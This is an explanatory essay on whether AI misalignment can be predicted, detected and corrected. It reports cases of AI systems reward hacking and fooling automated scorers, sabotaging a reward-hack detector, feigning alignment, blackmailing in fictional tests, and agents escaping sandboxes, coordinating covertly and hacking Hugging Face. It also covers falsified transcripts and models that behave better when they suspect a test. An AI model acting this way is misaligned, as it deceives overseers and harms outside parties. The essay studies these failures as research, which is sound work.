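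Amodei could still be right despite the change of priorities, since his 2027 goal is still open and a scan could detect faults without explaining everything else. But neither leading team now puts most of its effort into the complete map that once seemed the natural way to build such a scan. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei by a researcher who used to be more hopeful, argues that these tools are worth having as one safeguard among several but won't be highly reliable. So far, that forecast looks better than Amodei's.

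Some newer work is more encouraging. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy describes a list of activations in ordinary words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so leaving something important out of a description usually lowers the reward. The method helped Anthropic diagnose faults in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a plausible one could still be misleading. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

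Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether superposition is common. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) reports that Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds generally, researchers could study neurons directly, and whole networks might be much easier to understand than most have assumed. Africa calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

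testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, describes related work in which Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This is impressive, but people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unusual situations, and an average can hide those. The loss would also rise by about 2.9% on average if it tripled on one text in a hundred and rose by 0.9% on the rest.

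### A narrow fault that spread

Developers might be able to predict a model's behaviour from its training even if they can't explain the mechanism. But an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, shows how badly such predictions can go wrong.

Researchers took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. They then asked the new model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave advice that could have seriously hurt the user.

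| Further training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Secure code | 0% |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for a security class | about 0% |
| Insecure code supplied without warning | about 20% |

The insecure code was the same in the last two rows, so bad code alone didn't cause the change. It apparently mattered that the assistant was putting an unsuspecting user at risk. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6%. Some other models showed the effect more weakly, but the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

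Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. This model gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions when the marker was present, but the rate was below 0.1% when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker would almost certainly have judged the model safe.

A survey before publication found that experts considered the main result highly unexpected. This is fairly direct evidence about prediction, because these experts knew how language models worked but didn't foresee what a small, simple change to training would do.

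Researchers have learned quite a lot about how training makes a model misaligned. OpenAI's researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that is most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore it. With some mixtures of good and bad training data, the feature became more active even though the model still passed ordinary tests.

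One plausible explanation is that pretraining had already given the model a detailed idea of what malicious people are like. Such a person would quietly sabotage a user's code, so the extra training would have strengthened the whole character and not only the coding habit. Carlsmith pointed out that models learn about honesty from human writing, and they learn about villains from the same writing.

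### Cheating in realistic training

Many developers have accidentally rewarded a model for cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what such rewards can do to a model. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. One way to cheat was to end the program with a code that means "success" before any test could fail.

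As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on all their measures of misalignment, although nobody had rewarded it for any of the other bad behaviour. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half the time its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. They also asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, in a coding environment like those where people use Claude. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and the tools it produced were on average only 65% as effective as those from a normal model.

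Standard safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. A company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers had more success with a stranger remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated at almost every opportunity, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. People who bluff at poker don't usually become liars at work, because everyone at the table has agreed to the bluffing. Permission to cheat may work similarly, by stopping training from connecting cheating with being a bad character.

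The 12% figure comes from an experiment, not from a product. The researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work, and they thought ordinary safety tests would easily detect the resulting misbehaviour. But developers do sometimes use faulty scoring by accident, and the study shows how a mistake in programming tests could change much more than how a model writes code. This supports step 4 of the argument for alarm, even if the model has no single long-term aim.

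### Teaching a model why

Researchers have also found training that spreads good behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this.

They first wrote thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts where the AI refused to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little, but training worked much better when the AI in the transcripts also discussed the values behind its choice. They then tried conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for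 a crime. Text length is in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Extra training | Text used | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI refuses to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI refuses and discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

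The advice conversations contained no tools and gave the AI no chance to act for itself, yet they improved its test score as much as 28 times the amount of text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also did better on a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

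Training a model on something close to the test can therefore leave most of the problem in place while removing one way for developers to notice it.

Kutasov and colleagues also worked out a probable cause. The safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools. When the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI helped, even though they weren't about blackmail. Combined with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, the stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefits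 lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is an impressive diagnosis. The researchers tested competing explanations and found a remedy that worked beyond the conditions where they had applied it. But the remedy depended on details that would have been hard to guess. They had Claude draft each piece of advice and then rewrite it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training. In another experiment, training the model on good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when that behaviour came after an instruction to be ruthless.

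Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. They don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, or that their tests would find every situation in which Claude might do something catastrophic. Most of the experiments used smaller or older models, so nobody knows how well the methods will work on much more capable ones.

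Lindsey is less optimistic overall. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on ethical advice, which show that training can carry over to a very different situation, but developers still have to find out by experiment when it will. Lindsey was also writing seven months later, after his team had spent much of the year investigating misbehaviour in newer models.

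We can't conclude from these studies that bad behaviour spreads easily and good behaviour doesn't, because researchers are more likely to publish a narrow fault that spreads alarmingly than one that stays narrow. Training on insecure code written for a security class didn't lead to bad behaviour elsewhere, and most of the answers from the model trained on hidden security holes were still harmless.

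Developers can now find remedies faster. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests for ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. It succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. But the experience with blackmail shows that developers need to know more than whether the score on the target test improved.

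### What would settle the matter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute can fairly cite these results in support of step 2. Developers don't know what they have made until they test it, and the two best-known interpretability teams no longer prioritise a complete explanation. The results give less support to the institute's claim that training will almost certainly produce disastrous aims. The models in these experiments behaved like villains from human writing and didn't seem to acquire goals that no human would recognise. A little more training often improved their behaviour a great deal.

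People who favour testing and correcting AI can cite blackmail by AI models as an example of their approach working as intended. Anthropic found the behaviour, explained it and nearly eliminated it from its tests within about a year. But Anthropic could begin only after somebody had thought of the right test, and its first remedy would have looked like a success without the separate audit. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if he doubts that today's methods will keep working.

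Narayanan and Kapoor see the unpredictability of models as a reason to rely on controls outside the model. A limit on an agent's payments, for example, works however the agent was trained. But they also want developers to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and MacDiarmid's study complicates that proposal because the model in it sabotaged this kind of tool.

The best evidence on step 2 would be a record of successful predictions. Before anyone tested a new model, its developer would publish a forecast of how often it would misbehave in many different situations, including some unlike anything in its training. The forecast would have to come from the training data, the rewards or the model's internal workings. Outsiders would then run the tests and calculate

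average error = average of (forecast rate − observed rate)²

The forecast would also have to be more accurate than a guess that the new model will behave like the last one. Suppose the last model misbehaved 5% of the time in each of two situations, and the new one misbehaves 1% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. Guessing no change gives an average squared error of (4² + 15²) ÷ 2 = 120.5. A developer who forecast 2% and 15% would have an average squared error of (1² + 5²) ÷ 2 = 13, and would evidently know something about what the training had done.

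Researchers can already explain and predict a little of what training produces. Google DeepMind recommends falsifiable predictions as a test of understanding and gives an example. If a model's refusals depend on a single pattern in its activations, removing that pattern should make it comply with harmful requests, and it does. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues predicted, before training, which datasets would make two small open models more malicious, more flattering or more likely to make things up. But they had chosen those traits in advance, and the developer of a much larger new model would also need to foresee faults that nobody had thought to look for.

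If developers made accurate forecasts for several generations of models, including after a major change in training methods, step 2 would look much weaker, because they would have a sound basis for prediction without a finished theory. If they kept missing serious faults, it would be hard to defend relying on such systems where a mistake could kill millions of people. Even a good record would cover only the faults that testers could bring out afterwards, and a model that behaved well only during tests would make an overly optimistic forecast look correct.

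## Whether dangerous behaviour shows itself before it does great harm

People who favour testing and correcting AI as it is built reject step 5, that the harm may be beyond correction, because they expect a survivable warning first. A model that behaved well only during tests would be an especially serious problem for their view. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The case is unusually good evidence about step 5 because investigators could read much of what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another at the time.

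### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of 898 cybersecurity tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. It put each agent in a sandbox and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't plan to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI offers to customers.

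The agents discovered one another through a shared internal service and turned it into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The three investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Without any person telling them to, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

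The trouble had started two months earlier. Most of the dates below come from a separate technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file, and more agents began leaving notes | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet when they weren't supposed to | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of this and some message board activity |
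| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run probed OpenAI's research network | Staff responding to an alert found the message board but advised that the run needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brought down the shared service | Staff fixed the faults they had found, cleared the board without realising its importance, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | No known response |
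| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The first note appeared 60 days before the break-in, and staff knew about a message board two weeks before the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

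### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, and they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early news reports said they were trying to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. OpenAI hadn't included a check on the method, so days of hacking did nothing for their scores. Ngo and colleagues had worried about systems that learn to pursue the score itself, and these agents came close to doing that.

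The persistence came partly from tasks that offered no safe way to stop. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. An agent with an impossible task could either fail or keep looking for something else to try, and OpenAI had trained the main model to keep trying.

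OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of another useful skill. It trains models to share work with other agents through an approved tool, and some seem to have carried the habit over to settings without the tool. An agent would leave a note in a shared place, often just as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note and realise that another agent was there.

Once the agents were in contact, they changed one another's aims. One agent recognised that running its own code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and held back. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and when Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it. But some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving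 private data. One wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

OpenAI went back over the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It found that some of this behaviour, including attempts to search for hidden files or test the limits of the model's tools, had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was using, changed the time, and received a reward for doing so.

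The communication figures show how easily people can miss such a trend. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly steady during training, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. If agents sent 1,000 unauthorised messages in both the first and last weeks of training, but the number of serious ones rose from 10 to 100, someone tracking only the total would see no change. OpenAI noticed the rise only after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

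OpenAI had also left out many of the protections it gives its customers' models, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. When it tested the effect of the protections after the incident, it found that agents working on ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven. The real effect might have been larger, because seven agents might never have found one another, or smaller, because one persuasive agent can recruit many more.

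OpenAI got this improvement without retraining the model, which is encouraging for people who rely on controls around a model. But an agent whose behaviour changes a hundredfold with its instructions may be hard to trust under instructions that nobody has tried. The most capable models also spend their first weeks inside the company that built them, and OpenAI had fewer safeguards for internal use than for the public.

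### A failure of prediction and a survivable warning

People who are alarmed about AI can point out that OpenAI understood the separate causes of this incident but didn't foresee their combined effect. Researchers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade, and OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to be persistent and to cooperate. Afterwards, OpenAI explained the incident quite convincingly as the result of a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents.

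Rare events become likely when a company runs enough agents, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of setting up a message board, and others will join once a board exists. Someone who tests 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But in a run of 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one sets up a board is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

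Tests of single agents may therefore say little about what a large group will do.

People who favour testing and correcting AI can reply that this is roughly what a useful warning looks like. The attack didn't affect OpenAI's customers, and the harm to Hugging Face was limited. The agents misbehaved openly, long before they could have resisted being switched off, so this wasn't a treacherous turn. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers, and in their chains of thought the agents plainly described their attempts to fool the automated scorer.

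In response, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for customers, moved staff to security and alignment work, and at the end of August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

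OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though part of its confidence comes from testing the monitors on an attack it had already studied. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June people investigated an alert, found the message board and let the run continue.

The incident therefore supports the claim that serious faults first appear in milder forms better than it supports the claim that people will then correct them. The fault appeared several times in milder forms, but people saw these and didn't stop the tests. Christiano worried that people would fix every small failure and so never get a medium-sized warning, but here they let several small failures pass and a medium-sized one followed.

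The harm was small, but OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. The attack died down from 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, about a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, so they had no particular reason to destroy anything or to keep going after their runs ended. Agents with the same abilities and a more ambitious aim could have done far more damage.

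In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot" and accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

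### What outsiders could check

Most of what people know about the causes comes from OpenAI. It invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate, but asked them to look only at events between 26 June and 13 July. That left out the signs in May, the behaviour that grew during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI also didn't ask them to judge how it had investigated the incident or what it planned to change.

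The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned on two, but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they explained what was missing. They studied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, but the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

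The investigators think OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a good example. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but such a worry is hard to avoid when outsiders can investigate only if the company agrees.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its scorers and monitors finally see. Both may be right if they mean different records, but outsiders can't easily find out. Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which matters because instructions seem to have made such a difference.

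A fuller investigation would test OpenAI's explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Researchers could then retrain the model without the tasks that rewarded tampering. If the retrained model behaved well on ExploitGym, OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody outside the company has yet been able to check it in this way.

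### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

The attack was larger than other known incidents, but there were earlier signs of trouble. In May, two months before the attack, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a sandbox, inventing results or hiding what they had done. The incidents show that several developers have the problem, but their number doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unrecorded or how many tasks the agents completed properly.

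After the attack, other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, reported escapes by their own models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Anthropic's cases show how long such an incident can stay hidden. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into real systems belonging to other organisations. Each time, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

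Anthropic found three of these incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that it found only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

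Finding only four serious cases in 481 million transcripts is fairly reassuring about how common this behaviour is, but people may be slow to notice it when it happens. One of the incidents went undiscovered for about seven months, although the evidence was in the company's own files and Claude had apparently made no special effort to hide it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. While it was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had no part in the test, to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and introduced live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. By October it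 had resumed most of the paused tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This warning also led to a correction, but again only after the model had acted against somebody outside the test.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

The Hugging Face agents left investigators a lot of written material, but warnings will be less useful if models behave differently when they think they are being tested, and models increasingly recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

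A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure when this does change a model's behaviour, by looking inside the model and scoring each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts from one automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly says whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

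A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce its cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

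At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the simpler kinds of reward hacking, because Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of a larger set of reward-hacking tasks. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a badly designed score, and it sometimes gave a false account of what its code did. The model may have become better at spotting artificial temptations without becoming much more honest.

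Some arithmetic shows how this could mislead a developer. If a model suspects a test in a fraction r of cases, then

measured misbehaviour = r × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 43% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 22%. If a later version suspects 96% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate will fall to about 8%. The new model will look nearly three times as safe, although it behaves just as badly when it thinks a situation is real. The input figures come from different models and different kinds of test, so they only illustrate the problem. A developer that knew both misbehaviour rates and how often the model suspects a test could correct for this, which is a good reason to publish all three.

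Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK institute's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with bad arguments, that the people it was attacking were also simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

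That seems right, since Mythos 5 targeted a real developer even if it thought it was only in a test. But it makes test results hard to interpret, because both good and bad behaviour may result from the model noticing the test. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the incident, and Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing the test.

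Companies can try to make tests more realistic, or change a model's activations so that it is less likely to recognise a test, as Anthropic has done. They can also monitor models outside tests. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK institute, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

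### Safe because they aren't capable enough

If tests and monitoring don't settle whether a model has dangerous aims, its developer can still argue that the model isn't capable enough to do great harm. This argument is an important part of the case that present models are safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The evidence included the company's experience with earlier models, its tests of the current ones and its monitoring of how staff use them. The report also acknowledged that this conclusion might be wrong, because the models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, or their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as the models grew.

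Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

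The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and may have underrated safeguards they had no chance to examine. The company could also have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, although it removed nothing. But if they are right, the good news about the July models will not hold indefinitely. A company that relies on its models being unable to do great harm has to know when that stops being true and have something else to rely on by then.

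Anthropic has set thresholds meant to give it advance warning. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered one of them, which is meant to show that AI might soon speed up AI research dramatically. METR, which had much more access to private information this time, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

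## Whether safety work can keep pace with capability

Step 3 of the argument for alarm is that AI is becoming capable faster than people are learning to make it safe. Researchers can plot capability month by month but have no similar measure for safety, so they have to judge progress there from separate results in areas such as interpretability and monitoring. Still, the rate at which capability grows gives some idea of how long a safety project can take before its results are out of date.

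### How fast the tasks are getting longer

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for t months, horizons would grow by a factor of

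2^(t ÷ 3.6)

At this rate, the length of tasks that models can do grows about 10-fold in one year and 1,024-fold in three. A team that starts a three-year safety project on today's models would finish it when models could do tasks a thousand times as long. If the starting length is 27 hours, those tasks would take a person nearly 14 years of full-time work. What the team learned from today's models might not apply to the models available by then.

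The trend seems more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But over three years, even a 10% change in the doubling time either way would put total growth anywhere between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR used more capable people to time the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

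Increasing task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it gives less reason to doubt the recent doublings, since difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range.

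The more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's internal records, this time requiring success 80% of the time. One projection for September 2026 gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, which is the fairer test, the gap shrinks to between 33 and 41 times but is still very large.

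Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. Four months is a short period, and staff may give a better model harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, the "27 hours" figure does not mean that a company can delegate a job of that length without supervision. If Naam is right about the trend as well as the level, safety researchers have more time than METR's figures would indicate.

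### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

Progress on another measure, pretraining loss, has sped up more sharply. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of it in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that this score is key to understanding AI progress because most other techniques draw on abilities that pretraining has already produced.

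The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same material from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. These numbers look tiny because they are logarithms. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between, is

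perplexity = e^loss

if the logarithms are natural ones. The old rate cuts perplexity by about 2% a year and the new one by about 14%. Under the usual scaling laws each further drop in loss costs more computing power than the last, so a slowdown would have been less surprising.

The bend in the loss trend may have a fairly dull explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If so, the bend reflects delayed gains arriving at once. Averaged over the four years, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a third of the new one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is partly an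 artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test material was small.

Loss also fails to capture much of a model's capability. GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but its loss was hardly better. In a cleaner example from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability while GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

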